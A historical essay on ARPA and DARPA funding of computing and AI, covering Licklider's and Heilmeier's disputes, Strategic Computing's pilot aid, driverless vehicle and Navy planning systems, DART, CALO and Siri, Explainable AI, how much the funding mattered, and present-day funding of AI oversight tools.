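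Licklider wrote that ARPA's leadership increasingly disliked research that had no military "buyer" ready to take it over. AI was in particular trouble because the agency had spent more than $50 million on basic AI research over more than ten years. A new director would naturally ask what the country's defence had gained from it, and most people who heard the question answered "I don't know" or even "nothing". The spending total depends on what one counts. Planning notes from that spring gave a figure of more than $35 million, which Newell also remembered Heilmeier using, according to Telepolis's *Creating the Needed Interface*, a history of the office.

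IPTO answered with examples that programmers would appreciate more than generals. It credited AI research with a large part of time-sharing, with interactive debugging and with the pushdown list, which stores data so that the last item added is the first removed. It also pointed to programs that matched human experts in narrow fields. DENDRAL worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, MYCIN diagnosed blood infections, and MACSYMA did advanced algebra. Licklider thought that when defence officials asked about the payoff, they really meant intelligent weapons. They would have understood intelligent support systems, he wrote, but "weapon systems dominate support systems" in their minds. Yet the department spent more on operations and maintenance than on buying equipment.

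That remark identifies a real disadvantage for augmentation, since a tool that helps people think is nearly always a support system. But Heilmeier's own list of what IPTO could do for the department was not a list of weapons. He wanted computers to:

- read Morse code through noise and other signals;
- pick out key words in a stream of speech;
- understand speech more fully, if the military had a clear use for it;
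- solve the department's "software problem";
- make a real contribution to command and control;
- help another ARPA office with sonar.

Licklider regretted that many of his own priorities were missing from Heilmeier's list. Some were augmentation, such as a system to guide poorly trained mechanics through the repair of complex equipment, and some were automation, such as automatic interpretation of photographs. He also wanted people to be able to talk to computers in ordinary speech, whereas Heilmeier's second item was a machine that would listen in people's place. Both men's lists mixed augmentation and automation. They disagreed mainly about how soon a project needed a customer. Licklider summed up Heilmeier's basic question as who in the department needed the work and was "willing to put up some money on it now".

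### Heilmeier's questions

Heilmeier became known for a set of questions he expected anyone proposing research to answer, and DARPA still uses them. The table applies them to the Morse-code reader he wanted and to an imaginary computer system to help military planners think through unclear problems. The answers are illustrative and do not come from actual proposals.

| Question | Morse-code reader | Thinking aid for planners |
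|---|---|---|
| What are you trying to do, without jargon? | Turn noisy radio signals into text | Help planners make better decisions |
| How do people do it today, and what are the limits? | Operators listen and write; each can follow few signals | Meetings, maps and notes; nobody has measured the limits |
| What is new, and why should it succeed? | A better way to separate signals, testable on recordings | Linked files and displays; success depends on new working habits |
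| Who cares, and what difference would it make? | Listening posts, which could cover more channels | Every headquarters might gain, but none has a budget for it |
| What are the risks? | Too many errors in heavy noise | Planners may not learn it or may not think any better |
| What will it cost, and how long will it take? | A fixed sum over a few years | Hard to say, because the tool and its uses develop together |
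| What are the midterm and final tests? | Share of characters correct, compared with an operator | No agreed measure of a better decision |

The Morse-code reader does well on every question, but the thinking aid does badly on the customer, the schedule and the tests, even though it might be worth far more if it worked. Its sponsors could improve their chances by choosing a narrower task, such as Licklider's repair guide, which would pass easily. Researchers could have mechanics with and without the guide repair the same faults, then compare their times and mistakes, and the services already had large maintenance budgets. Vehicle maintenance was also one of the areas where Heilmeier hoped for a "silver bullet", his term for the kind of striking result he wanted from ARPA.

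Automation projects could fail the questions too. In August 1975 IPTO told McCarthy that ARPA's headquarters would not fund his work on formal reasoning at the level he had requested, because understanding mathematical proofs had "small bearing on tangible Defense problems". In the same message, IPTO welcomed the way he had redirected his work on computer vision. The questions therefore favoured narrow tasks with an owner and a measurable result, whether a machine did the task or helped a person do it.

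### The case for Heilmeier

Much of Heilmeier's criticism was fair, as Licklider admitted. He wrote that IPTO "is (and always has been) weak" in its connections with the parts of the department that were supposed to use its results. Roberts, for one, had taken little interest in military systems. The office had judged research mainly by asking the researchers it funded, who had little reason to notice that nobody outside their community was using the work. Licklider thought that basic science itself suffered from "playing so much to itself". He proposed adding engineers, companies and military laboratories to the community so that new programming methods would reach ordinary military software in three years instead of thirty.

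Heilmeier was also willing to listen. Licklider found him bright and energetic, and reported that he had warmed to speech understanding within a few days. He planned to keep IPTO's total AI budget the same but have it cover some applications too. It was also reasonable to want the National Science Foundation to share the cost of basic research, since ARPA was paying for most of the country's work on AI. Clear tests agreed at the start might have prevented the quarrel over HARPY.

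Heilmeier's approach was weak because it let existing customers veto things they had never seen. When Roberts was planning the ARPANET, people from the Defense Communications Agency, the military's communications office, called him crazy and booed his speeches. Most of IPTO's contractors would also have voted against the network. If Roberts had needed a willing buyer before he began, he would probably not have found one. The network was already running by 1975, but Licklider reported that Heilmeier still wasn't fully convinced that sending data in packets was useful.

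### Which work lost

By the time Licklider sent his message, Heilmeier had decided that ARPA would stop funding AI as open-ended research. It would redirect most of the work towards testing what AI could already do for the military, and would extend some contracts for only about six months in the meantime. Licklider expected large deferrals in all of IPTO's basic research programmes. He wrote that he was torn between fighting the change, trying to contain it and joining it in order to steer it.

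Licklider left later that year. IPTO's directors had usually chosen their own successors, but Heilmeier picked David Russell, an Army colonel already in the office. Roberts, who had brought Russell in, valued him as a manager but said he had no particular background in computing. Telepolis argues that the office then shifted from interactive computing back to command and control and gave less of its money to universities. Yet it acknowledges that some of IPTO's most important research, including much of the development of the internet, came in the following decade. Networking had found military customers by then. Roberts told Norberg that an Army group had wanted to try packet radio, which sends data between computers without wires, and that having a customer was always valuable.

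ARPA cut research on both augmentation and automation in the 1970s, and the evidence does not show that it turned from the first to the second. Engelbart lost support for his augmentation research, and researchers who wanted to build robots or machines that could reason lost theirs too. ARPA also did not fund the speech programme's second five years. Projects of both kinds survived when they had a use that officials could recognise. Feigenbaum's group applied AI to interpreting sonar, one of Heilmeier's favourite subjects. A new programme on "intelligent terminals", meant to make computers easier to use, escaped the order to shift towards applications because its planners had specified from the start who would use the results.

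## Pilots' aids and driverless vehicles: from Strategic Computing to explainable AI, 1983–2021

After Heilmeier, researchers who wanted ARPA's money for AI had to name a military use for their work. In 1983 the agency, by then called DARPA, announced a much larger AI programme, Strategic Computing, which was to spend about $1 billion over ten years on machine intelligence. DARPA promised three military applications: an assistant for fighter pilots, a land vehicle that drove itself, and a system to help Navy staffs manage a battle. Because two of these would help people and the vehicle would operate without a driver, the programme comes close to a comparison of augmentation and automation under one sponsor.

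The fullest account is Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA commissioned the history and gave them some of its records, but withdrew its support before they finished.

The three applications resulted from a disagreement. Robert Kahn, who ran IPTO, wanted to advance chips, parallel computers and AI software together and see what uses emerged. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, thought Congress and the armed services would pay only for products. Japan's government had recently announced its "Fifth Generation" computer programme, which alarmed Congress and helped both men. The published plan included Kahn's research and Cooper's products without reconciling them. The research and the applications started at the same time, so the companies building the applications had to begin with whatever technology they could buy.

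### Federal AI money moves towards applications

Federal spending on AI more than doubled in the programme's first years, and most of the increase went to applied research. The National Research Council gives these figures, in millions of dollars:

| | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 44.1 | 63.1 | 81.5 | 85.5 | 86 |
| Applied research | 61.5 | 94 | 170.5 | 171.5 | 188 |
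| Applied share | 58% | 60% | 68% | 67% | 69% |
| Applied share without Strategic Computing | 22% | 33% | 40% | 48% | 46% |

DARPA budgeted all of Strategic Computing as applied research, and the council warns that such labels are somewhat arbitrary. But the last row shows that the rest of the government's AI spending also shifted toward applied research, whose share doubled. Funding for basic research still nearly doubled.

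The recipients changed as well. Licklider had concentrated IPTO's AI money on a few universities, but Strategic Computing committed about 60 per cent of its funds to industry. More than 20 of its 30 main contractors for software and AI were established defence companies.

### A planning aid for the Pacific Fleet

The Navy's staff at Pearl Harbor had to know which ships in the Pacific were ready for duty and which could replace a ship that dropped out. To help with this and related work, DARPA and the Navy planned five expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from specialists. The first, FRESH, monitored the fleet's readiness and helped the staff assign ships.

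The developers worked in a room near the operational headquarters. Their computers received the same data as the headquarters but had no connection through which a mistake could affect real ships. Naval officers tried each version and told the developers what to change. A prototype arrived in June 1986, and the staff could question it in ordinary English, using a vocabulary of about 5,000 words. According to Roland and Shiman, by 1987 the Navy used FRESH routinely, and it did in 90 minutes work that usually took the staff 15 hours, though that figure doesn't measure the quality of the plans.

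Carnegie Mellon University built a second aid, the Combat Action Team, for the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson*. It assessed threats to the ships around the carrier and recommended responses. Exercises in May 1986 convinced the Navy that it was useful, although it was too slow to keep up with events. The researchers had no security clearances, so the Navy removed all the secret information before returning the system to them for improvement. They had to guess what information the program would need and test the program on invented data.

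Even so, Roland and Shiman count battle management as a success that left the Navy with two working expert systems.

### The Pilot's Associate

The pilots' aid, called the Pilot's Associate, also combined five expert systems. One would plan the mission, one would watch the aircraft's equipment, one would assess the situation outside and one would suggest tactics. The fifth would manage communication with the pilot, including spoken commands in a noisy cockpit. The pilot would still decide what to do.

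The Air Force wanted this system. Its laboratory in Ohio did most of the planning, and a group of experienced aircrew advised the developers. In February 1986 DARPA chose two competing teams, awarding $13.2 million to one led by Lockheed and $8.8 million to one led by McDonnell Aircraft. Each company paid half the cost of its team's work because it hoped the work would help it win the contract for the next fighter.

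At a demonstration in March 1988, McDonnell's team did badly and Lockheed's did very well. Carl Lizza, an Air Force scientist who took part, thought Lockheed had shown the technology's promise in a believable flying situation. Shortly afterwards, DARPA told the Air Force to stop experimenting and produce something that could go into an existing aircraft, using computers already available. A presidential commission had recently urged DARPA to build more prototypes for the services, and it was under pressure to show results.

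The engineers now had to make the system respond as fast as a pilot needed, so they chose a more conservative design. The final demonstration in June 1992 was officially an "unqualified success", but Lizza called the behaviour of the cockpit displays "anything but intelligent or intuitive". No Pilot's Associate had entered service by the end of the decade.

### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

Kahn had first proposed an underwater vehicle, which would have had no terrain to cross and few obstacles to avoid. The Navy was already doing secret research in that field, so DARPA settled on a land vehicle for the Army, though the Army showed little interest in it.

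The vehicle had to recognise a road from camera images while it was moving. DARPA estimated that this would take 10 billion to 100 billion instructions a second, but the machines of 1983 managed 30 million to 40 million. The vehicle therefore needed computers that were at least 250 times faster and small enough to fit inside it. Clinton Kelly, who managed the applications, asked vision researchers what schedule was realistic and then, as he recalled, "sort of added twenty percent". When the researchers objected, he settled for targets that they still considered too hard.

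The aerospace company Martin Marietta won the main contract, worth $10.6 million, in August 1984. It built a white fibreglass box ten feet high on eight wheels, with a video camera at the front. One program found the edges of the road in each image and calculated a line of points down the middle. A second compared those points with earlier ones, rejected results that looked wrong, and plotted a path. A third steered the vehicle along the path.

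In May 1985 the vehicle followed 1,016 metres of road in 1,060 seconds, slower than a person walks. It steered by sight for 870 metres and used stored data or dead reckoning for the rest, as the rules of the demonstration allowed. DARPA said this was 100 times faster than any earlier autonomous vehicle. In the summer of 1987 the vehicle crossed open country on a route it had planned itself, avoiding bushes and gullies. By November it averaged 14 kilometres an hour on the road, reached 20, and drove around plastic rubbish bins.

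But its performance changed with the light. Low autumn sun glittering on pebbles in the road caused errors, as did shadows, patches of new asphalt and dirt that other vehicles had tracked onto the road. The engineers found no single method that worked everywhere. One program assumed the road was flat. Another handled hills but failed on curves. A third handled both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

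The demonstrations hindered research because preparing for them left the engineers little time to try risky ideas from the universities. They ran more than 400 tests in the two months before one demonstration. In November 1987, the day after the vehicle's best public showing, a review panel met at the test site, and panel member Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon called the project "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the milestones and offered the vehicle to researchers as a test bed, but few used it. An Army officer had also complained that the vehicle would be an easy target because it was so large, slow and white. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, after a first phase that had cost over $13 million.

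Carnegie Mellon had meanwhile built a research van, NavLab, with DARPA's money. It was slower than Martin Marietta's vehicle, but its builders could fail in private. NavLab continued after Strategic Computing ended, and a successor built on an Army vehicle reached 62 miles an hour on the highway.

### Did being an aid make the difference?

The Navy's aids came into use and the driverless vehicle did not, but Roland and Shiman give two explanations that have little to do with whether augmentation is the better approach. The first is that the Navy helped to design and pay for its systems, while the Army did not get involved. The second is that expert systems turned out to be good at planning, while computer vision advanced much more slowly than DARPA had hoped.

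Later events support the first explanation. In the early 1990s DARPA began new work on driverless ground vehicles, this time with the Army's full backing and some of its money. A committed customer could therefore sustain an automation project. The Pilot's Associate never entered service, even though it had a keen customer and left the decisions to a person.

However, one advantage of the fleet's aid did come from augmentation. FRESH was useful even when it was the only one of the five planned expert systems in operation, because the staff still did the rest of the work. A vehicle that can see the road for 86 per cent of a journey is useless without a driver. An aid can be useful before it is finished, which gives its users a reason to ask for the next version.

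This advantage depends on how much time the user has. A fleet planner with hours to spare can check a doubtful recommendation, but a pilot in combat may have only a few seconds, so a cockpit aid has to be fast and nearly always right. In that respect the Pilot's Associate was more like the driverless vehicle than like FRESH. Three projects are too few to separate the effects of time, technical difficulty and a willing customer.

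DARPA did not conclude in favour of either aim. Jack Schwartz, who took over its computing office in 1987, thought AI lacked the basic ideas it needed and compared pursuing machine intelligence to rowing to the moon. His office's budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989, while he protected the work on parallel computers. DARPA published no annual report on Strategic Computing after 1988 and closed the programme's accounts in 1993, having spent just over $1 billion.

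### DART and the claim that it repaid DARPA

The programme's best-known success, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), was a late addition. It helped military planners work out how to move troops and equipment to a distant war. Such a plan has to match units and cargo with ships, aircraft, ports and dates, and one late ship can upset many other entries, so planners needed to find conflicts and revise the plan quickly. Three organisations documented the system for DARPA in *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992). One of them was Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), Licklider's old firm.

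American forces used DART to plan deployments to Saudi Arabia after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. BBN also built a version that planners could talk to. Bates, Ellard and colleagues describe it in *Using Spoken Language to Facilitate Military Transportation Planning* as a way to show the military value of DARPA's speech research.

Many accounts of DART include the claim that it repaid everything DARPA had ever spent on AI. This claim can be traced to an endnote in Grosz and Davis (1994), in *A Report to ARPA on Twenty-First Century Intelligent Systems*. According to the note, the agency had won an award for DART, and its former director Victor Reis "was subsequently quoted as saying" that the system justified the agency's entire investment in AI. The note gives no source or date for the quotation, and no calculation. The American Association for Artificial Intelligence had produced the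 report to advise the agency on which AI research to fund next, so its members had an interest in the claim.

The claim then changed as people repeated it. The National Research Council cites the 1994 report and keeps its wording. Roland and Shiman, who present the claim as hearsay, apply it only to the AI spending in Strategic Computing. By the mid-1990s there was another version, credited to the US Department of Commerce, in which DART had paid back all the government's investment in AI over 30 years.

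By the council's figures, DARPA spent about $735 million on AI from 1984 to 1988 alone, so for the claim to be true, DART would have had to save more than that in a single campaign. This is conceivable, because the United States moved about half a million troops to the Gulf. But showing it would require an estimate of what the deployment would have cost with the older planning tools, and none of the three sources, the 1994 note and the two histories, contains one. Reis's remark is good evidence that the agency's leadership valued DART highly, but not that DART produced a financial return.

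### From CALO to Siri

In 2003 DARPA returned to the idea of an assistant for people whose work was mostly reading, writing and meetings. Its Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL) programme funded two main projects. SRI, Engelbart's former employer, led the larger one, the Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes (CALO), and Carnegie Mellon built the other, RADAR.

CALO was meant to sort its user's email, prepare documents for meetings, keep track of tasks and arrange a calendar. Specialists had to write down the rules for the expert systems of the 1980s, which was slow and left the programs useless outside a narrow subject. CALO was supposed to learn much of what it needed from its user's actions and corrections. Its developers tested it by comparing a copy that had learned from use with one that had not.

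The test of RADAR measured something closer to what a sponsor of augmentation would want to know. In *Evaluation of an Integrated Multi-Task Machine Learning System with Humans in the Loop* (2007), Steinfeld, Bennett and colleagues asked people to take over planning a conference in the middle of a crisis, with a backlog of email. One group had ordinary office software, another had RADAR with its learning turned off, and a third had the full system. The learning improved people's overall performance. Engelbart's laboratory never produced a comparison like this for NLS, although planning one conference is a much narrower task than the problems he had in mind.

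SRI set up a company, Siri, in 2007 to sell an assistant for mobile phones. One of its founders, Adam Cheyer, had been a leading engineer on CALO. Siri released its application in February 2010. Apple bought the company two months later and built the assistant into the iPhone in October 2011.

Siri was much simpler than CALO. It could find a restaurant, send a message or set a reminder when a user asked aloud, but it left out most of CALO's ambitious features, such as learning how one person's projects, colleagues and documents fitted together. By the three questions used earlier for photo-interpretation, the user set the goal and Siri automated a small task. Siri therefore brought to a mass market the parts of an office assistant that needed the least understanding of the user's work.

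### Explainable AI

David Gunning, who had managed PAL for DARPA, later started the agency's Explainable AI programme, which comes closest to a precedent for funding oversight tools. By the mid-2010s neural networks could classify images and play games extremely well, but even their designers often could not tell why a network had given a particular answer. From 2017 to 2021 the programme paid researchers to build systems that could explain their outputs. These were meant for analysts deciding whether to accept a program's recommendation, and for operators of autonomous machines, who need to know when to rely on a machine and, afterwards, why it acted as it did.

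Eleven teams, most of them led by universities, developed explanation methods. A twelfth, at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory helped with the evaluation. DARPA wanted the teams to measure whether users liked the explanations, could predict what a system would do, trusted it to the right degree, and did their own task better.

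*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson et al., 2019) illustrates the method. The Oregon State University team showed 124 people an AI agent playing a simple strategy game, then tested how well they understood it. One group saw a map of the parts of the screen that most affected the agent's choice, a second saw bars showing the different rewards it expected from each possible move, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Only the group with both explanations did significantly better than the group with none, so either explanation alone might have looked helpful without adding much.

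Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) reviewed the whole programme in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program*. The programme's researchers had run studies with about 12,700 participants. Roughly 1,900 of them were supervised by a researcher, and the rest took part on their own, for example through an online labour market. The most widely supported finding, from all eleven teams, was that people preferred systems that explained their decisions over systems that did not.

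Evidence that explanations improved people's work was weaker and came with conditions. According to the retrospective, explanations helped performance only when the task was hard enough that users needed them, and they could make performance worse because interpreting them took effort. They were most useful when the AI was wrong and in unusual cases, which is encouraging for oversight because those are the cases an overseer most needs to catch. But each finding came from only one or two teams, and the teams tested different systems on different tasks, so the retrospective could not give an average effect. It was also written by people who had managed or evaluated the programme, although they reported results that did not flatter it.

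One of the programme's later experiments shows that users can misjudge a system even when it comes with explanations. Nourani and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI Systems*, gave people a program that recognised activities in cooking videos and asked them to check whether cooks were following kitchen rules. Participants who first met questions that the program handled well made significantly more mistakes, because they relied on it too much. Those who first met its weak points made fewer mistakes but underestimated what it could do.

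## What the programmes achieved and how much the funding mattered

Popular histories often trace the laptop and the internet directly to ARPA's contracts. That account combines three claims that need separate evidence: that researchers built something useful, that it did the job the sponsor had paid for, and that nobody would have built it without the funding.

Whirlwind began at MIT as a flight simulator for the Navy. MIT never delivered the simulator, and the project went far over budget. But its engineers built a digital computer that could respond to events as they happened, along with the magnetic memory it needed. The Air Force used the results in its air-defence system, SAGE, which was out of date by the time it was complete. According to the National Research Council's *Innovation in Information Technology* (2003), the company that wrote SAGE's software had trained more than 10,000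 people in computing by 1963, and 6,000 of them had already left for other employers. Both projects disappointed as military equipment but benefited the computer industry. The industry might have managed without them, though, since businesses would eventually have wanted fast, reliable memory too.

### From ARPA's contractors to Windows

Fong (2001), in *ARPA Does Windows*, credits the US government with much of the research behind the graphical interface (the windows, icons and mouse that let people use a computer without memorising commands), though not with the whole personal computer. Fong set out to disprove Bill Gates's claim about the personal computer industry that "all this happened without any government involvement". Gates said this in May 1998, on the day the Justice Department sued Microsoft under competition law.

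Robert Taylor was the main link between ARPA and PARC, the research centre Xerox opened in Palo Alto in 1970. He recruited many of PARC's computer scientists from groups he had funded while at ARPA. He hired Butler Lampson, Charles Thacker and Charles Simonyi together from Berkeley's time-sharing project and its commercial offshoot. He also hired Alan Kay from Utah, where Taylor had awarded $5 million to build up computer graphics. Kay's supervisor had given him Sutherland's Sketchpad thesis at their first meeting. About a dozen people came from Engelbart's laboratory. Xerox could recruit this way because ARPA had already built the groups. The field was so small that American universities awarded only 19 doctorates in computer science in 1966.

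In 1968 Taylor and Licklider described a computer for each user, with a large screen, a keyboard and a mouse. Taylor proposed in 1971 that PARC build one, and by 1973 PARC had built the Alto. Its screen was the size of a sheet of paper and had half a million dots that the computer could turn on and off separately, so it could show any typeface or picture. Thacker designed the machine, Lampson and Simonyi wrote its first word processor, and Kay led the work on windows that could overlap and move.

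Xerox built nearly 2,000 Altos, at more than $16,000 each, but neither the Alto nor its commercial successor, the Star, became a business. Other companies learned from them by visiting PARC and hiring its staff. In December 1979 Steve Jobs and about a dozen Apple executives and programmers saw the Alto, after Apple had arranged for Xerox to buy $1 million of Apple's shares. Apple was already developing a computer called the Lisa, which then had no mouse and could display only ready-made characters. Larry Tesler, who gave one of the demonstrations and soon moved to Apple, said the company then "completely redefined" the Lisa. The Lisa sold badly in 1983, but Apple reused its interface in the Macintosh, launched in January 1984. Some fifteen people eventually moved from PARC to Apple.

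Microsoft learned from both companies. Simonyi showed Gates the Alto in November 1980, joined Microsoft three months later and managed the teams that wrote Word and Excel. Gates saw a Macintosh prototype in 1981 and started work on Windows. In 1983 he hired Scott MacGregor, who had overseen the Star's windows, to lead the engineering.

### What industry added

Fong's evidence of influence is strong, because people took specific designs with them from one employer to the next. But companies also paid for much of the invention. PARC developed overlapping windows, the cut and paste commands, and a screen that showed pages as they would print. Apple contributed pull-down menus and icons that users could drag and double-click. The National Research Council concludes that the personal computer developed "mostly in industry", with federal money important for some early ideas such as the mouse. This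 is compatible with Fong's argument, which is about the interface rather than the whole computer.

Fong also oversimplifies the history by saying that Engelbart took the idea of augmentation from Licklider. Engelbart had the idea nine years before Licklider published *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, and ARPA's contribution to his work was money.

The cheap hardware developed separately. Intel delivered the first microprocessor in 1971, and hobbyists built small computers around later ones. The early Altair had no screen or keyboard, so its owners entered programs by flicking switches. In 1981 IBM introduced a personal computer that ran on typed commands, and with a spreadsheet program it gave businesses what they wanted. Microsoft did not have a fully functional graphical interface until Windows 3.0 in 1990. A large market for personal computers therefore existed before most buyers had used a mouse.

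Without ARPA's interface research, cheap personal computers would probably have arrived at about the same time, but easy-to-use ones would probably have come later. These accounts give no estimate of how much later. Some public money also supported the hardware, since the Air Force and NASA had once bought the chip industry's entire output, but that money did not come from ARPA's computing office.

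### The wait for results

The National Research Council found that a major new idea takes at least 10 years, and more often 15, to go from first research to commercial success. The mouse took 20 years to get from Engelbart's laboratory to the Macintosh. Serious work on speech recognition began in the early 1970s, but the first successful continuous-speech product for personal computers didn't appear until 1997. When Heilmeier asked in 1975 what AI had done for defence, the work Licklider had started was about twelve years old.

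The council presented its examples in a chart known as the "tire tracks" diagram because of its parallel lines for university research, industrial research and products. Hill, a computer scientist, notes that a later version shows personal computers passing $1 billion in annual revenue in the mid-1980s and $10 billion in the early 2000s. Because all the lines lead to large industries, the chart shows how long successful ideas took but not how often a funder waits 15 years and gets nothing. People have also used it in presentations to Congress, where examples of success are more persuasive than a success rate.

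Results often differed from the original goals. The National Research Council's *Continuing Innovation in Information Technology* (2012) compares the two for several fields. Computer graphics began as a way to display text and pictures on a screen and led to the graphical interface. Networking was meant to share computers and data, and it also produced e-mail. AI researchers were trying to simulate human-level intelligence, and the council lists antilock brakes and better ranking of web searches among the unexpected results. This is a good record for a funder who wants any valuable result, but less encouraging for one who wants a particular kind of technology to arrive first.

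ARPA's stated purpose was command and control, and networking was the research most likely to have served it. The Defense Communications Agency took over the ARPANET in 1975, and the Defense Department later adopted the internet's protocols for its own operations. The interface research probably reached most of the armed forces through commercial computers, as it did everybody else.

### ARPA's share of the field

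In the spring of 1975 an IPTO planning note put ARPA's share of AI funding at "75% ?" and said that it was not sound for so much to come from one source. The question mark is in the original, so even the office that spent the money was guessing. The National Research Council's figures show how much such shares depend on what one counts:

| What is counted | Who paid | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The computer field in the 1950s | Federal government | About three-quarters |
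| IBM's research and development in 1963 | Federal government | About 35 per cent |
| Defense Department basic research in computing, to about 1970 | IPTO | Most |
| Defense Department applied research in computing, to about 1970 | IPTO | About half |
| University research in computer science, 1973 to the 1990s | Federal government | About 70 per cent |

Companies paid for much more of the work outside universities. In 1984 IBM alone still did half of the computer industry's research and development.

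A large share of spending does not by itself show a large counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened with the funding and what would have happened without it. Suppose ARPA paid $75 of every $100 spent on AI. Without ARPA, the field would have had $50 if other sponsors had replaced a third of ARPA's money, and $75 if they had replaced two-thirds. ARPA's share is the same in both cases, but the field would have lost twice as much in the first.

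### Would it have come anyway?

Researchers outside ARPA were working on several of the same ideas. At least two of them invented packet switching, the method of cutting a message into blocks that can travel separately. Paul Baran developed the idea at the RAND Corporation in 1961 while designing a network that could survive a nuclear attack, and Donald Davies arrived at it independently at Britain's National Physical Laboratory in 1965. ARPA was therefore not necessary for the idea. The example is much weaker evidence against the importance of public money, because RAND depended on government contracts, Davies worked for a government laboratory, and AT&T, the company best placed to build such a network, did not take part in the ARPANET.

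Interactive computing had other supporters. Kita (2003), in *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*, describes how the Digital Equipment Corporation modelled a commercial machine, the PDP-1, on Wesley Clark's computers at Lincoln Laboratory. The PDP-1 was cheap enough that users would not ordinarily have to share it with many others. Licklider used the prototype in 1959, three years before IPTO opened. Bolt, Beranek and Newman was selling time-sharing by 1963, although it was one of the defence-funded firms where the idea had developed.

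Public funding made a clearer difference when a company had invented something but had a reason not to sell it. In the 1970s IBM saw relational databases, which store information in linked tables, as a threat to its existing database products. Researchers at Berkeley developed their own version with money from the National Science Foundation and two military offices, then started a company to sell it. DARPA and the Office of Naval Research had both turned the project down because the Defense Department was already paying for other database research. If either had been the only funder, the project might have ended. IBM also invented RISC processors, which use a simpler set of instructions, but held them back for fear of hurting sales of its other machines, until DARPA paid for more research at Berkeley and Stanford.

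AI is probably the best example of the funding having a large effect. IBM and AT&T started small AI programmes in the 1950s, but cut them back and turned to more practical subjects when products looked more than a decade away. The computer scientist Elizabeth Mynatt said in a talk that AI "was kept alive in universities for decades" (Computing Community Consortium, 2025). She was arguing for more federal funding, but the companies' retreat supports her claim. By contrast, companies invested heavily in personal computers and their interfaces. ARPA may therefore have brought forward AI research by more than it did tools for human thought, even though Licklider is better known for the tools.

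Many of the histories also depend on people who received or managed the money. Rosenzweig (1998) points out in *Wizards, Bureaucrats, Warriors & Hackers*, a review of books about the internet, that Bolt, Beranek and Newman suggested and partly funded Hafner and Lyon's popular account of the ARPANET, which centres on the company. Norberg and O'Neill's standard history of IPTO came out of a Defense Department contract, which also paid for 45 interviews that other historians have used extensively. Roberts and others spoke frankly in them about their own methods, but interviews with the people an agency backed leave out the people it rejected, who might have known what else was possible.

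### Tools for people and tools for control

Even if ARPA's funding made a large difference, the people it helped were not necessarily the ones who needed protection. In *The Closed World* (1996), Edwards argues that Cold War officials came to imagine the whole world as a system they could watch and direct from a centre, and that computers made this seem possible. His examples include the SAGE air-defence system, Vietnam War military technology and Ronald Reagan's plan for missile defence in space. In *Cyberpunks in Cyberspace*, he wrote that computers helped create "new forms and locations of authority" as well as new military capabilities.

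On this view, a better display for a commander is both augmentation and a means of central control. The commander still sets the goals and makes the decisions, but that does not help anyone harmed by them. Edwards also connects human-machine psychology to AI through Harvard's Psycho-Acoustic Laboratory, where Licklider worked during the Second World War. On his account, both fields treated the mind as a kind of information machine, so they were always closer than the contrast between augmentation and automation suggests.

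Rosenzweig finds Edwards's book brilliant in places but objects that it never explains how computing would have differed without defence money. Edwards argues that digital computers displaced analogue ones partly because they suited centralised command. Rosenzweig asks whether we would otherwise have analogue computers on our desks, or no computers at all. Much of the interface research also ended up in machines that individuals owned, which complicates Edwards's argument. Rosenzweig traces the internet both to Cold War command and to the decentralised counterculture of the 1960s. A weaker form of Edwards's criticism still holds: a tool that makes its users more capable protects other people only if the users want to protect them.

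### What helped people oversee machines

Most of these achievements made computers more useful without making them much easier to oversee. The mouse, overlapping windows, e-mail and three-dimensional graphics help someone checking a machine no more than they help anyone else. Siri and the military planning aids were also built to get work done.

Interactive debugging did more for oversight, because programmers could examine a program as they worked instead of waiting for a batch job to fail. Time-sharing also created a need to restrict programs, because one user's mistake could damage another user's work. MIT's MULTICS system, which ARPA funded, controlled which data and programs each person could use. Researchers at Bell Laboratories who had worked on MULTICS then wrote Unix, a simpler system based on it. Access controls like those in MULTICS can also limit what an AI agent can read or change.

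Programmers and users needed these tools for their daily work, and ARPA did not fund them as protection against autonomous machines. DARPA's Explainable AI programme was the only large effort here whose main purpose was understanding AI systems, and it began more than fifty years after IPTO opened. Ordinary debugging was little help with neural networks because it shows only which instructions a program carried out. Access controls avoid that problem because they restrict what a program can do whether or not anyone understands it.

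## What funders of AI oversight and reasoning tools support now

Several governments, philanthropies and AI companies now pay for tools meant mainly to help people check AI systems or reason better about them. Some of the money goes to software that leaves the judgement to people, and some to AI agents that do the checking, proving or bargaining themselves.

### Calls to redirect the money

*How AI Fails Us*, a 2021 policy brief from Harvard's Ash Center, criticises the pursuit of large autonomous systems that outperform people. It argues that this pursuit treats intelligence as solitary when it is social, and concentrates power in an engineering elite. It urges funders to support tools that help people cooperate, as Wikipedia and Taiwan's digital democracy project do, and cites personal computers and the internet as earlier successes of that approach. The history supports this only in part,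 because IPTO, which paid for much of the early work on interactive computing and networks, was also the main American supporter of AI research.

In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed "defensive acceleration". He wanted developers to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, without giving a central authority more power.

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, comes closer to a plan for funders. It concedes that companies will build most valuable AI applications soon after they become feasible, so nobody could bring one forward by decades. A funder might speed up a fashionable product by only weeks, but could speed up one that is less profitable or harder to imagine by many months or even years. Forethought thinks a short lead could be enough while AI is improving quickly. If a dangerous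 capability will arrive in 20 months and the defence against it in 23, speeding up the defence by four months means it arrives first.

Forethought suggests four ways to gain that time:

- collect training data for the task and write tests that show whether a system does it well;
- build software around existing models to improve their performance;
- persuade the people who control computing power to spend it on protective uses;
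- remove other obstacles, such as poor interfaces and institutions that are not ready to adopt the tool.

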